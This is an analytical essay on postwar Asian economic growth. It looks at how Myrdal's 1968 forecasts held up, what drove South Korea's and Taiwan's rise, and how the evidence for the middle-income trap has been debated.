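When Nayyar, an Indian economist, published his book to mark the fiftieth anniversary of *Asian Drama*, Asia was producing almost a third of the world's output, and its average income was moving towards the world average. The largest change was in China, which now makes more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. By the World Bank's count, close to 800 million people there have left extreme poverty since the late 1970s.

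Rodrik describes the growth as arriving in waves: Japan in the 1950s, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore in the 1960s and 1970s, then Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, then China from the 1980s, and Vietnam and India from the 1990s. He adds that each wave largely surprised the rest of the world.

Myrdal was clearly wrong about trade. Exports drove growth in most of these countries, and world trade was expanding quickly while he was writing. Kanbur reads him more charitably, noting that his words applied to the region's traditional exports. The Asian countries that grew fast did move from those products into factory goods, often behind protective tariffs at first. This supports part of Myrdal's argument, but not his claim that world trade had stopped stimulating growth.

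Most of Asia's famous successes don't count against Myrdal's book as a whole, because it covered India, Pakistan, Ceylon and Southeast Asia and left out China, South Korea and Taiwan. Of the countries he covered, Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand soon did better than he expected. He was closer to the truth about Burma and the Philippines than the World Bank had been, and India's income per person grew slowly for more than a decade after he published. India's is still only about a fifth of the world average at market exchange rates, while Malaysia's is close to that average. A single forecast for all of Asia in 1968, optimistic or pessimistic, would have been wrong about much of the region.

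Myrdal's attention to inequality has also lasted. José Antonio Ocampo, a Colombian economist, sums up Nayyar's evidence as a massive fall in poverty alongside rising inequality, both within and among countries. But inequality did not stop growth as reliably as Myrdal's circle suggests. It was low in South Korea and Taiwan when they grew fastest, while in China it rose steeply during the boom.

Myrdal's view that little would happen without a capable state has found the most support. Ocampo sees the Asian record as one of effective governments carrying out sensible industrial policies. Peter Bauer of the London School of Economics objected in 1968 that Myrdal made material progress depend on state action. Economists still disagree about how much of the growth governments caused.

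State capability is hard to use in forecasting because observers tend to call a state capable after its economy has grown. In Easterly's data for 1960 to 1985, politics in South Korea and Taiwan were much less stable than in Hong Kong and Singapore, and South Korea had coups in 1961 and 1979. Burma's generals easily enforced their decisions after 1962, and they used that power to close off the economy. A forecaster applying Myrdal's condition in 1968 needed to tell a soft state from a strong one, and useful strength from harmful strength, before the economic results were known.

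### Did births fall, or did population matter less?

In the 1930s, Myrdal and his wife Alva warned that Swedes were having too few children, and Sweden's parliament passed much of the family policy they proposed. In Asia he feared, like nearly everyone else, that people were having too many. The reasoning was the subtraction used in the capital projections, in which each point of population growth reduces growth in income per person by a full point. This assumes that the additional people add nothing to output.

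Birth rates fell quickly. South Korean women had about six children each in 1960 and fewer than three in 1980, by World Bank figures. In Singapore the number fell from almost six to about two by the mid-1970s. The forecasters were therefore wrong about the size of these countries' populations, though rising incomes and schooling were among the causes of the fall, as one would expect if Myrdal's circle was running upwards.

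The effect of population growth on income growth looks too small to account for much of the error. Easterly reproduces a regression by Ross Levine and David Renelt that covers 102 countries from 1960 to 1989. Among countries with similar investment, schooling and starting income, one extra point of population growth went with about 0.4 points less growth in income per person. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to about 0.8 points, and even 0.8 is less than the full point assumed in the simple calculation. If the central estimate is right, income per person would grow about 0.8 points a year faster in a country that cut its population growth from 3 percent to 1. South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore were growing by about 6 percent a year per person, and their populations grew only somewhat more slowly than those of the typical country in the sample.

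Singapore is the exception, and it fits poorly with Myrdal's warning. The regression leaves about 2 percentage points a year of its growth unexplained in both the 1970s and the 1980s. When Easterly measures growth per worker instead of per person, the unexplained part shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.5 points, because Singapore's labour force was growing much faster than its population. The children whose numbers had worried Myrdal were reaching working age, and they had fewer children of their own to support. Singapore had jobs for them, without which they would have been a burden.

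India is the better test of this fear because births there fell late. Its economic growth picked up in the 1980s, when women were still having between four and five children on average. The population has more than tripled since 1961, to over 1.4 billion, and income per person is several times higher. Forecasters who expected huge population growth in India were right, but they were wrong about its effect on incomes.

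The most urgent fear had been about food. Those forecasts failed because the seeds Rosen had mentioned raised India's wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, and this increase had little to do with births or jobs. Myrdal had argued, against the fashion for heavy industry, that Asian living standards depended on getting more out of the land.

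## How South Korea and Taiwan got past the predicted barriers

South Korea and Taiwan had redistributed their farmland long before Myrdal's book came out. In 1942, under Japanese rule, more than 70 percent of Korea's farm households were tenants. Under a law of April 1950, the South Korean government bought the land of absentee landlords and any land above 3 hectares per household, and sold it to the people who worked it. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation*, compared 125 counties before and after the reform. Where tenants had farmed 10 percentage points more of the land, rice yields later grew by about 5 points more. Their explanation is that a tenant who hands over half the crop keeps only half of what any extra work produces.

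In 1949 Taiwan's government capped farm rents, which averaged about 57 percent of the crop, at 37.5 percent. It then sold off public land, much of it taken from Japanese sugar companies, and from 1953 it made larger landlords sell to their tenants. In the typical township, the share of farm households that owned all their land rose from 32 percent in 1950 to 64 percent in 1961. Rice yields rose by more than 40 percent over those years, and historians have usually credited the reform. Kim and Wang (2024), in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*, found that the sale of public land explains at most a sixth of that rise. Breaking up private estates had no measurable effect on yields, perhaps because it left many farms too small.

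Economists also disagree about whether land reform moved people into factories. In *Redistributive Land Reform and Structural Change in Japan, South Korea, and Taiwan* (2018), İşcan credits it with at least half of the shift of workers out of farming in each country. Kim and Wang find that Taiwan's public-land sales kept people in farming, while the break-up of estates pushed women into manufacturing.

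The political effect may have mattered more. Rodrik argues that neither government faced powerful landowners or industrialists, because the Japanese occupation had broken these groups in Korea, the settlement of mainland Chinese had done so in Taiwan, and land reform had weakened them in both. Myrdal had expected a privileged upper class to keep Asian states soft, and dependency theorists had expected landowners to side with foreign business. By the mid-1950s neither country had a landowning class strong enough to do either.

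Both countries also had far more children in school than was normal for their income. Rodrik estimated what a country as poor as each of them would typically have had in 1960:

| 1960 | South Korea, expected | South Korea, actual | Taiwan, expected | Taiwan, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary enrolment | 57% | 94% | 62% | 96% |
| Secondary enrolment | 10% | 27% | 12% | 28% |
| Literacy | 31% | 71% | 36% | 54% |

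Most of South Korea's progress in education was recent. Scitovsky's *Economic Development in Taiwan and South Korea* puts its literacy rate in 1945 at 13.4 percent. Primary enrolment rose by 39 percentage points between 1938 and 1955, and land reform explains only a little of that rise. Kim and Lee's largest estimate implies that a county farmed entirely by tenants gained only about 11 points more than one with no tenants. Whatever the cause, the children whom forecasters had counted as extra people to feed grew up to be workers whom factories could train.

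### Aid without much growth

American aid filled much of the gap that worried Rosenstein-Rodan. By Scitovsky's figures, it averaged 8.3 percent of South Korea's output before 1965 and 5.1 percent of Taiwan's until 1966. Irwin (2025) reports in *From Hermit Kingdom to Miracle on the Han* that the aid paid for about 70 percent of South Korea's imports and 75 percent of its investment in buildings and equipment between 1953 and 1961.

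Yet South Korea's living standards in 1959 were not much higher than in 1945, and its exports fell from 40 million dollars in 1953 to 16 million in 1958. One reason was the way the aid worked. South Korea advanced won to the American-led forces, and Washington repaid it in dollars at the official exchange rate. An advance of 100,000 won brought in 10,000 dollars at 10 won to the dollar, but only 5,000 at 20. President Syngman Rhee therefore kept the won heavily overvalued, which made Korean goods too expensive to sell abroad. The overvalued won also let him reward supporters with licences to buy cheap dollars. A country could get the foreign capital that the projections called for and still grow little if its government had reasons to keep a policy that held exports down.

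### One price for foreign currency

Taiwan's currency was overvalued too. At the end of 1953, firms were filing 3,729 applications a week for import licences, and the government could grant only 7 percent of the foreign currency they requested. Imported woollens sold in Taiwan at a premium of 350 percent, so many firms stood to gain more from a licence than from a better factory. These figures come from Irwin (2021), *How Economic Ideas Led to Taiwan’s Shift to Export Promotion*. He also quotes the view in a UN survey published in 1960 that in most of Asia "rising exports are unlikely to play a leading role" in development.

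In 1954 the economists S. C. Tsiang and T. C. Liu proposed that Taiwan devalue its currency, adopt a single exchange rate and let exporters sell the right to the dollars they earned. They convinced K. Y. Yin, an engineer who had become one of the government's main economic officials. The finance minister objected that a devaluation would raise prices and do little for exports, and he resigned in 1958 when President Chiang Kai-shek sided with Yin. In April 1958 the government reduced five exchange rates to two. It devalued from 25 to 36 Taiwan dollars per US dollar in November, and moved to a single rate of 40 in July 1960.

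Irwin credits ideas for Taiwan's reforms, because the island had no economic crisis, new leadership or strong export lobby at the time. *American Diplomacy and Export-Oriented Industrialization on Taiwan* (2020) traces the reforms to American influence on the ruling party. Irwin's account allows for this influence, since the committee in charge was deadlocked until an official returned from Washington and confirmed that aid would fall.

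South Korea took longer and nearly chose self-sufficiency over exports. An elected government devalued from 65 to 130 won per dollar in early 1961, in return for American aid. Exports reached 41 million dollars that year, twice the 1959 figure. But General Park Chung-hee, who seized power in May, wanted heavy industry and self-sufficiency. The United States refused to finance a steel mill and blocked a possible West German loan for one. By 1963 inflation was close to 30 percent, foreign currency reserves had halved in eighteen months, and two bad harvests had brought the country near famine. The Americans held back aid until Park agreed to devalue, and on 3 May 1964 he moved the rate from 130 to 255 won.

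Six days later Park offered control of economic policy to Chang Ki-young, a newspaper executive and former central banker. Chang's team opened a foreign currency market in March 1965 and let exporters import materials duty-free. Banks lent to exporters at 6.5 percent, while other borrowers paid 16.5 percent, and up to 26 percent from that September. The government set export targets, and from February 1965 until his assassination in 1979 Park chaired a monthly meeting where officials reviewed progress and companies brought their complaints. Exports rose from 0.7 percent of output in 1959 to nearly 10 percent a decade later.

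Both countries had industrialized, as Prebisch urged, but they did it by exporting manufactured goods, which most Latin American governments had neglected. They also closed Chenery and Strout's trade gap by raising exports, which the two-gap calculations had largely taken as given.

### Machines, licences and heavy industry

The exports paid for machinery. In both countries investment rose from about 10 percent of output in the late 1950s to 30 percent in 1980, and domestic savings rose almost as much. Foreign companies owned little of the new industry. Scitovsky puts their share of investment in Taiwan's manufacturing at 6.5 percent between 1967 and 1975. In South Korea their share was just as small until 1972, when it rose to about 20 percent, mostly Japanese investment.

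Local firms bought the technology instead, though it was not always easy to use. Hyundai, a Korean construction company that went into shipbuilding, imported a design from a Scottish firm whose yard could build only half a ship at a time. Hyundai also built its ship in two halves, which did not quite fit together. In Taiwan, the Electronic Research and Service Organization, a state laboratory founded in 1974, acquired chip-making technology from the American company RCA and trained engineers who later moved to private firms. Both countries got round the barrier that Baran and Frank had described, though they still depended on technology from the centre, as Cardoso had expected.

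Park eventually got his steel mill, although the World Bank had refused to support one in 1969 because it judged that South Korea "had no comparative advantage" in steel. Park wanted the mill partly for military reasons. Also in 1969, President Nixon had told America's Asian allies to take over more of their own defence, and South Korea had no arms industry. Between 1973 and 1979 the government steered cheap loans to steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals.

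Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared these industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing before and after 1973. Output grew by over 100 percent more in these industries than in the rest, and output per worker was more than 15 percent higher. The gains lasted after the programme ended, and industries that bought the new steel and chemicals also expanded. The state steel company, POSCO, later became what the World Bank itself called "arguably the world's most efficient producer of steel" (quoted in Rodrik).

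Lane's method shows that the favoured industries pulled ahead of the others, but not that the country as a whole gained, because the money might have earned more elsewhere. The economist Ian Little calculated that the return on investment in South Korea fell from 31 percent a year in 1963–73 to 18 percent in 1974–79, and blamed the programme. The oil shock of 1973 probably caused part of the fall. Still, the Bank had been wrong to assume that a country's weakness in an industry would last, much as Rosenstein-Rodan had been wrong to assume that low savings would last.

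### Trade opening or investment?

Economists have argued for forty years about which of these steps caused the growth. Irwin considers the exchange rate central. In his account, South Korean exports started growing after the first devaluation, before Park had an export policy, and their success persuaded him to adopt one.

Rodrik accepts that exporters needed a realistic exchange rate but doubts that it set off the boom. He measures how profitable exporting was compared with selling at home, with subsidies included. In South Korea, this measure was at most 10 percent higher in 1964–65 than in the two years before, and lower than in 1959–60. Exports were also less than 5 percent of the country's output around 1960, too little to pull the whole economy along. Turkey made exporting over 50 percent more profitable in the early 1980s, and its exports boomed, but private investment fell.

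Irwin cites a partial answer to this from Leroy Jones and Il SaKong. Before the reform, a businessman with a licence for cheap dollars could double his money in a few months. Once everyone paid the same price for dollars, he had to build something customers wanted. The reform could therefore have changed a great deal even if the average profit on exports hardly moved. On this view, it raised investment as well as trade.

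Rodrik attributes their success to governments coordinating investment. Suppose that a steel mill and a shipyard would each earn 5 million dollars a year if both existed, but that either would lose 3 million without the other. Neither investor wants to go first, so neither builds. If the government promises to cover any loss, both build, and the government never has to pay. Rodrik thinks this problem is worst in countries with educated workers and little capital, as South Korea and Taiwan were. In 1975, when a shipping slump led customers to cancel their orders with Hyundai, Park kept a promise of this kind by forcing Korean refineries to ship their oil in Korean-owned tankers.

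The founders of the Lucky-Goldstar group, now LG, solved the coordination problem within one company. They made face cream, could not find good plastic caps for the jars, and started a plastics business, which led them into electrical goods and oil refining. Rodrik's statistical evidence is the rise in the rate of profit in Korean manufacturing from 9 percent in 1951–53 to 35 percent in 1963–70, while investment was soaring. Returns normally fall as capital accumulates. But better exchange-rate policy could also have raised profits, and Rodrik calls the evidence for coordination circumstantial.

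### How much did the state direct?

The American political economist Alice Amsden went further in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), writing that the state had started every major move into new industries in the 1960s and 1970s. She dismissed the reforms of the mid-1960s as "nothing more than a footnote". Robert Wade made a similar case for Taiwan in *Governing the Market* (1990). Taiwan's government supervised the building of the island's first plant for PVC, a common plastic, and handed it to a private owner in 1957. After three more private producers entered the industry, the government forced all four into a joint venture with state companies that could supply a cheaper raw material.

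Larry Westphal, an American specialist on South Korea who was sympathetic to industrial policy, replied that nothing he knew of the country's economy supported Amsden's interpretation. He found that duty-free trade made up more than two-thirds of exporters' incentives in 1968, leaving aside the exchange rate. Lane and Irwin both stress that export incentives were also much the same for every industry before 1973. The government pushed firms to export but mostly let them choose what to sell. Amsden's description fits the 1970s better, although the state had owned the banks since 1961 and always had some say in who got loans.

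### Accumulation more than productivity

Alwyn Young, an economist who recalculated the region's growth figures in the early 1990s, asked how much of it simply came from using more machines and workers. Growth accounting, the method he used, splits up output growth like this:

growth of output = capital's share of income × growth of capital + labour's share × growth of labour + growth of total factor productivity

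Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that extra capital and labour do not account for. In a hypothetical economy, capital receives a third of income and grows by 12 percent a year, while labour receives two-thirds and grows by 4.5 percent. Together they add 4 + 3 = 7 points of growth. If output grows by 8.5 percent, productivity accounts for the other 1.5 points.

According to estimates Rodrik reproduces, productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year in South Korea (outside farming) and 1.8 percent in Taiwan between 1966 and 1990. It had grown by 2.0 percent a year in Brazil from 1950 to 1980 and 1.7 percent in Mexico from 1940 to 1980. "The Myth of Asia's Miracle", a 1994 essay by Paul Krugman, used Young's work to compare East Asia with the Soviet Union, which had also grown by building more factories. Krugman predicted that East Asian growth would slow, and it did, but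 by then South Korea and Taiwan were well on their way to being rich.

Young's result partly vindicates the economists who thought in 1961 that capital was the key, because capital accounted for most of the growth. But they had expected foreigners to supply much of the capital, and hadn't foreseen how much Koreans and Taiwanese would save. Young's accounting does not explain why people in the two countries invested so much, and Irwin, Amsden and Rodrik give different explanations.

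### War orders from the United States

The size of American aid supports Bilotti's view that East Asia owed its rise to the Cold War. *Geopolitics and Export Miracles* (Barteska, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 1946 and 1978 South Korea received $12.6 billion in American economic and military aid and Taiwan received $5.6 billion, while all of Africa received $6.9 billion in economic aid.

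Park sent troops to South Vietnam, and in March 1966 Washington agreed in return to buy Korean goods and services. The contracts came to 766 million dollars by 1974 and peaked at 2.9 percent of South Korea's output. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, cites estimates that all financial gains from the war equaled 7 to 8 percent of output in 1966–69. Barteska and colleagues linked the contracts to companies' export records and found that winning a first contract made a company 46 percentage points more likely to export and roughly tripled its exports, including sales to countries not involved in the war.

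Officials may have steered contracts to companies that were about to grow anyway. To check, the researchers compared exports with the targets that the government and each company had agreed on a year ahead. In the year of a company's first contract, its exports jumped but its target did not, so the jump seems to have been unexpected. But the Korean government also helped companies rig their bids and supported the winners in other ways, so the estimate includes some effects of Korean industrial policy.

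By this estimate, the contracts accounted for about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 1968. They cannot have started the boom, because exports had already grown more than sixfold between 1961 and 1966.

All these writers can accept that investment rose enormously, that much of it went on imported machines, and that exports had to pay for those machines. Rodrik writes that the investment boom would probably not have happened without the growth in exports. Irwin includes cheap credit among the policies that mattered. Barteska and colleagues find that companies with war contracts gained more from the heavy-industry programme of the 1970s.

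### The Philippines

The Philippines was the World Bank's favourite in 1957, and it shared many of the advantages that these explanations rely on. About seven in ten adults could read, much as in South Korea. It was an American ally with preferential access to the American market until 1974, and it too supplied goods for the Vietnam War. It also devalued its currency between 1960 and 1962, when the government lifted exchange controls and the peso fell from 2 to about 3.90 per dollar.

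Few Philippine factories turned to exporting. High tariffs kept the home market more profitable, and exporters had nothing like South Korea's cheap credit. Devaluation mainly benefited exporters of sugar, coconuts and timber. Families who owned many of the estates also sat in Congress, and the land reforms of 1963 and 1972 left most large estates alone.

Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos, in power from 1965 to 1986, increased investment in the 1970s largely with foreign loans, and gave monopolies and public contracts to his friends. Many of the projects earned too few dollars to repay the loans, and the country's foreign debt grew from about $2 billion in 1970 to more than $24 billion in 1983. Then foreign banks stopped lending, and the economy shrank by about 7 percent in both 1984 and 1985. The average income in the Philippines is now about a ninth of South Korea's at market exchange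 rates.

### What a forecaster could have seen in 1960

By 1960 South Korea and Taiwan had finished their land reforms and put nearly all young children in school. Published statistics recorded both changes, and the aid the two countries received was public knowledge. Taiwan had also devalued and unified its exchange rate by July 1960. Rosenstein-Rodan therefore ignored a good deal of available evidence when he forecast in 1961 that Taiwan would grow more slowly than any other country in the earlier table.

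South Korea was much harder to predict. Somebody who had foreseen Park's coup would have expected steel projects, inflation and a shortage of dollars, and would have been right until the end of 1963. The change of course depended on two bad harvests, American officials willing to hold back food aid, and Park's choice of Chang. No one in 1960 could have known about the Vietnam contracts either, or the round of trade talks that ended in 1967 and cut rich countries' industrial tariffs by about a third.

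Forecasters' avoidable mistake was therefore mostly in how they ranked countries. A careful forecaster could have put Taiwan near the top and South Korea above equally poor countries, but had no good reason to predict that incomes in both would nearly triple by 1976.

Forecasters who relied on the visible signs would have been wrong about other countries. Ceylon and the Philippines also had literate populations, and Rodrik's later equation, based on schooling, income and equality, predicts that India would grow two and a half times as fast as it did. Land distribution would have distinguished Taiwan from the Philippines, but economists did not begin to test whether equal landholding goes with faster growth until the 1990s.

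## The middle-income trap

By the mid-1990s South Korea and Taiwan were too rich for anyone to predict they would stay poor, and doubts shifted to the countries industrializing after them. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had also moved from farming into factory exports, but they grew more slowly after the 1997 financial crisis. In *An East Asian Renaissance* (World Bank, 2007), Gill and Kharas, the World Bank economists who named the middle-income trap, asked what might hold such countries back.

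Gill and Kharas accepted that a poor country could industrialize with cheap labour, but they worried about the years afterwards. As factories hire people from the farms, spare labour runs out and wages rise. Foreign buyers then move their orders for shirts and toys to a poorer country. Products that can support higher wages, such as machine tools and medicines, need engineers, research and well-known brands, and a newly industrialized country has few of these. The World Bank's slides on their book show such countries "squeezed between low-wage manufacturers and high-skilled innovators".

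Here are invented figures, in dollars, for three countries that could all make the same two goods:

| Country | Monthly wage | Assembly: monthly output per worker | Assembly: labour cost per 100 dollars of output | Machinery: monthly output per worker | Machinery: labour cost per 100 dollars of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 300 | 1,000 | 30 | 200 | 150 |
| Middle-income | 900 | 1,200 | 75 | 1,000 | 90 |
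| Rich | 4,500 | 1,500 | 300 | 6,000 | 75 |

The middle-income country loses assembly work to the poor one and machinery orders to the rich one. It can win machinery orders if monthly output per worker rises from 1,000 dollars to more than 1,200, which takes better engineers and equipment, or if wages drop below 750 dollars, perhaps because its currency loses value. The country can still export, but this competition keeps wages down until its firms learn to do harder things. The middle-income trap is the claim that this learning takes many countries a very long time.

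Gill and Kharas (2007), in *Successful Growth in Middle Income Countries*, a working paper based on the book, proposed escaping the trap through economies of scale, the savings from making a lot of one thing. As a country rises out of poverty, it usually spreads into more industries and grows by investing. They expected a middle-income country to specialize again, rely more on innovation than on investment, and put more of its young people through advanced education.

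This account does not justify the word "trap". Poor countries also have to learn unfamiliar work, as Hyundai did with its first ship, so the mechanism does not show that moving from middle to high income is harder than moving from low to middle income. In 2015, Gill and Kharas, in *The middle-income trap turns ten*, counted more than 3,000 articles on Google Scholar that used their term. They wrote that the term had meant "as much the absence of a satisfactory theory" as a pattern in the data, and that economists still had no reliable theory of how countries get from middle to high income. In hindsight, they would also have paid more attention to ageing populations, entrepreneurship and outside institutions that hold a government to its reforms.

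### Stuck below a line, or behind the United States

Writers use "middle-income trap" to mean either that a country fails to cross a fixed income threshold or that its income fails to rise relative to that of the United States.

The usual income thresholds are the World Bank's, which are based on gross national income (GNI) per person. GNI is output plus what residents earn abroad, minus what foreigners earn in the country. The Bank converts it to dollars using exchange rates averaged over three years, which it calls the Atlas method. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) lists countries as upper-middle-income if their GNI per person was between $4,636 and $14,375 in 2025, and as high-income if it was above that. The Bank raises the thresholds for inflation but not for growth in rich countries, so they stay roughly constant in real terms while American income rises further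 above them.

The line has no special economic meaning. According to Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?*, it comes from the Bank's lending rules in the 1980s and does not mark a natural gap in incomes. A country can also cross a line because its statistics were revised. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that Jordan moved up a group mainly because its statisticians found the economy was nearly 10 percent larger than they had thought, and that Togo did so because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7 percent.

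Suppose that a country starts at the very bottom of the upper-middle band, with 4,636 dollars per person, or 5.2 percent of the American figure of 88,810. To reach 14,375 dollars it has to multiply its income by 3.1. The table shows how long that takes at different rates of real growth per person, if American income grows by 1.5 percent a year:

| Growth per year | Years to cross the threshold | Income at that point, as a share of the US level | Years to reach half the US level |
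|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 38 | 9% | 154 |
| 5% | 23 | 11% | 67 |
| 7% | 17 | 13% | 43 |

The country growing at 3 percent never stalls, and it grows twice as fast as the United States every year. Yet it stays in the same income group for almost four decades, and when it leaves, it has 9 percent of American income. Countries that enter the middle-income range at the bottom, at 1,176 dollars, need 51 years to leave it at 5 percent growth, or 85 years at 3 percent.

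Malaysia looks a lot like the slow climber. It has been an upper-middle-income country for 37 years (Ang 2026, *The World Bank has elevated Vietnam and the Philippines to upper-middle-income status*). Its income per person was 12,380 dollars in 2025, up 6.5 percent in a year (The Star 2026, *The long climb to high income*). A country that started at the bottom of the band 37 years ago and grew 2.7 percent a year above inflation would now have almost exactly that income.

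Conversable Economist's blog post *The Middle Income Trap* (2024) uses the term more loosely still, including Japan and South Korea as examples because both slowed after decades of rapid growth. But both were rich, or close to it, when they slowed, and a definition that covers them covers nearly every country that has ever grown fast.

### Thirteen economies out of 101

The best-known evidence for the trap is that only 13 of the 101 economies that were middle-income in 1960 had become high-income by 2008. The figure appeared in *China 2030*, a 2012 study by the World Bank and a research centre of the Chinese government. *The Middle-Income Trap and East Asian Miracle Lessons*, a chapter published by UNCTAD, lists the 13: Equatorial Guinea, Greece, Hong Kong, Ireland, Israel, Japan, Mauritius, Portugal, Puerto Rico, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and Taiwan.

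The count measured income relative to the United States, which is why it included Mauritius. The Bank's own yearly classification still had Mauritius in the upper-middle group in 2008 and has put it above the high-income line only once since, based on its 2019 income. In 2025 its income was 14,040 dollars per person, just below the line. Equatorial Guinea got onto the list through oil and now has an income of 5,890 dollars per person. So two of the thirteen are not high-income today, while Poland, Chile, Panama and Costa Rica are high-income but not on the list.

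A success rate of 13 percent is hard to judge without something to compare it with. The middle-income range is so wide that a country starting near the bottom could grow quickly for all 48 years and still not reach high income. The 88 economies counted as failures include some that stagnated or fell back and others that rose a long way but were still short of high income in 2008. The count also doesn't show whether countries that were poor in 1960 did any better at reaching middle income.

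Other counts are higher. *The Economist* found 23 escapes between 1960 and 2022, and the World Bank later found 34 since 1990. Someone who read only the figure of 13 would have underestimated a typical middle-income country's chances of escape, at least if "high-income" means above the Bank's threshold.

### When fast growers slow down

Berkeley economist Barry Eichengreen and his co-authors Donghyun Park and Kwanho Shin studied when economic growth slows. As *Rethinking the Middle-Income Trap* summarizes their definition, a slowdown occurs when a country that has averaged at least 3.5 percent growth for several years then grows at least 2 percentage points more slowly, on average, from one seven-year period to the next. They counted only countries that had already reached 10,000 dollars per person, in 2005 dollars at purchasing-power parity.

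Eichengreen, Park and Shin found in 2011 that slowdowns typically came when income per person reached around $17,000 in 2005 international dollars. Growth per person fell on average from 5.6 to 2.1 percent a year, and about 85 percent of the drop came from slower growth in total factor productivity. This fits Gill and Kharas's explanation, in which a country runs out of easy gains from moving farm workers into factories and copying foreign methods.

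In 2013 the same three economists used newer data and found that slowdowns clustered at two income levels, 10,000 to 11,000 dollars and 15,000 to 16,000 dollars. Countries were less likely to slow if more of their people had secondary or higher education and if high-technology goods made up more of their exports. The estimate changed from one danger point to two in only two years, which suggests that forecasts should not rely much on the exact income level.

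A country can also slow down without being trapped. Japan, Spain and South Korea all slowed by this definition, and all are rich. China slowed too, but its growth per person fell from about 10.5 percent a year in 2003–10 to about 7 percent in 2010–17, which is still fast enough to double income in a decade. Eichengreen and his co-authors left out countries with incomes below 10,000 dollars per person, so we can't tell from their work whether middle-income countries slow down more often than poor ones.

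### The World Bank's report of 2024

By 2024 Gill was the World Bank's chief economist, and the Bank devoted that year's *World Development Report*, its main annual publication, to the trap. The World Bank (2024) said countries risk getting stuck at about 10 percent of American output per person, or 8,000 dollars at the time. It said more than 100 countries, including China, India, Brazil and South Africa, faced serious obstacles to becoming high-income in the next few decades.

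The Bank advised poor countries to concentrate on investment. Lower-middle-income countries should add "infusion", which means bringing in foreign technology and spreading it through the economy, and upper-middle-income countries should also add innovation of their own. South Korea is the Bank's model. Samsung once made noodles, then television sets with technology licensed from the Japanese companies Sanyo and NEC, and is now one of the two largest makers of smartphones. In Chile, salmon farmers adapted Norwegian methods and turned the country into a leading exporter.

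Gill warned that countries fail by depending on investment for too long or switching to innovation too early. This may be right, but it is hard to test, because after any stall someone can say the government changed course at the wrong time.

The Bank found that 34 middle-income economies had become high-income since 1990, and that more than a third of them, or at least 12, had either benefited from integrating with the European Union or discovered oil. It gave no exact figure in announcing the report. The EU members among the 34 include Slovenia, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Hungary, Poland, Croatia and Romania.

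Most countries cannot join the EU or find oil, so the odds for the rest are worse than the 34 escapes suggest. But the countries that joined the EU had to change their laws, open their markets and compete with German and Dutch firms, which is roughly what the Bank advises everyone to do, so their escapes were not just luck. The EU gave them unusual help and a strong reason to take that advice, and it is the kind of outside institution that Gill and Kharas thought they had neglected in 2007.

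Since the report came out, Costa Rica has become a high-income country with neither oil nor EU membership. Yeni Şafak's *Countries' Income Groups* lists Bulgaria, Palau and Russia as entering the high-income group in July 2024. Bulgaria and Russia fit the Bank's pattern, since Bulgaria is an EU member and Russia exports oil.

The World Bank's *The Middle-Income Trap* reports that the median income of middle-income countries has not risen above 10 percent of the American level since 1970. Part of this may come from the group's changing membership, since countries leave it when they become rich and poor ones join it at the bottom. The high-income threshold has also fallen relative to American income, from about 25 percent in 2007 to about 16 percent now. A group capped at about 16 percent will seldom have a median far above 10 percent, however well its members do.

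### Do middle-income countries stall more than others?

The usual evidence for a middle-income trap is that many countries have moved from low to middle income but only a handful from middle to high, as Brookings' *Is economic growth in middle-income countries different from low-income countries?* notes. But a trap should also mean that middle-income countries are less likely to move up than other countries with as far to go.

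Economists test for a middle-income trap with a transition matrix, a table of how often countries move between income groups over a set period. Suppose that in ten years 15 of 100 poor countries become middle-income and 10 of 100 middle-income countries become rich. The second rate could be lower because the middle group covers a wider range of incomes. If that range is twice as wide, a country crossing it at the same speed takes twice as long, so we should expect about half as many moves. Ten is more than half of 15, so these numbers would not show a harder step in the middle. One remedy is to divide incomes into narrower bands and check whether the chance of moving up drops in any of them.

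Fernando Im and David Rosenblatt of the World Bank did this kind of analysis in 2013, using both fixed income bands and bands relative to the United States, and found little support for a trap with either. Xuehui Han and Shang-Jin Wei got the same result in 2017 and rejected the idea that middle income in itself holds countries back. They then used a program that repeatedly splits middle-income countries by the factor and cutoff that best divide fast growers from slow ones. The fast growers were marked out by a large working-age population, stable prices and public finances, and a developed financial system. They were also marked out by an imbalance between the numbers of men and women, an odder result that may owe a lot to China. On this evidence, some middle-income countries have poor prospects for identifiable reasons other than their income level.

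*Tracking the Middle-income Trap* (Felipe, Abdon and Kumar, 2012) followed 124 countries from 1950 to 2010 and measured how long they had taken to get through its own income bands. The median was 28 years for the lower-middle band and 14 for the upper-middle one. A country counted as trapped if it had been in a band longer than the median. To avoid this, its income per person had to grow by at least 4.7 percent a year in the lower-middle band and 3.5 percent in the upper-middle one. Of the 52 middle-income countries in 2010, 35 were trapped, 30 of them in the lower-middle band.

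This rule has the advantage of identifying specific countries, but half of the countries that got through a band took longer than the median, so it would have classified them as trapped shortly before they escaped. Felipe and two colleagues moved toward this view in 2017. Using a longer record, they put the typical time in the lower-middle band at 55 years and described countries as making fast or slow transitions instead of falling into traps.

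The 2012 list has been a poor guide to which countries would remain middle-income. Of the five it placed in the upper-middle-income trap, Uruguay became high-income soon afterwards, and Saudi Arabia was already high-income by the World Bank's measure. Malaysia is still below the high-income threshold. Venezuela collapsed through misgovernment and Syria through war, neither of which has much to do with being squeezed between low-wage and innovative economies. Of the countries in the lower-middle-income trap, Romania and Panama are now high-income, and the Philippines and Sri Lanka became upper-middle-income in July 2026. The list did better on Brazil and South Africa, which are still middle-income.

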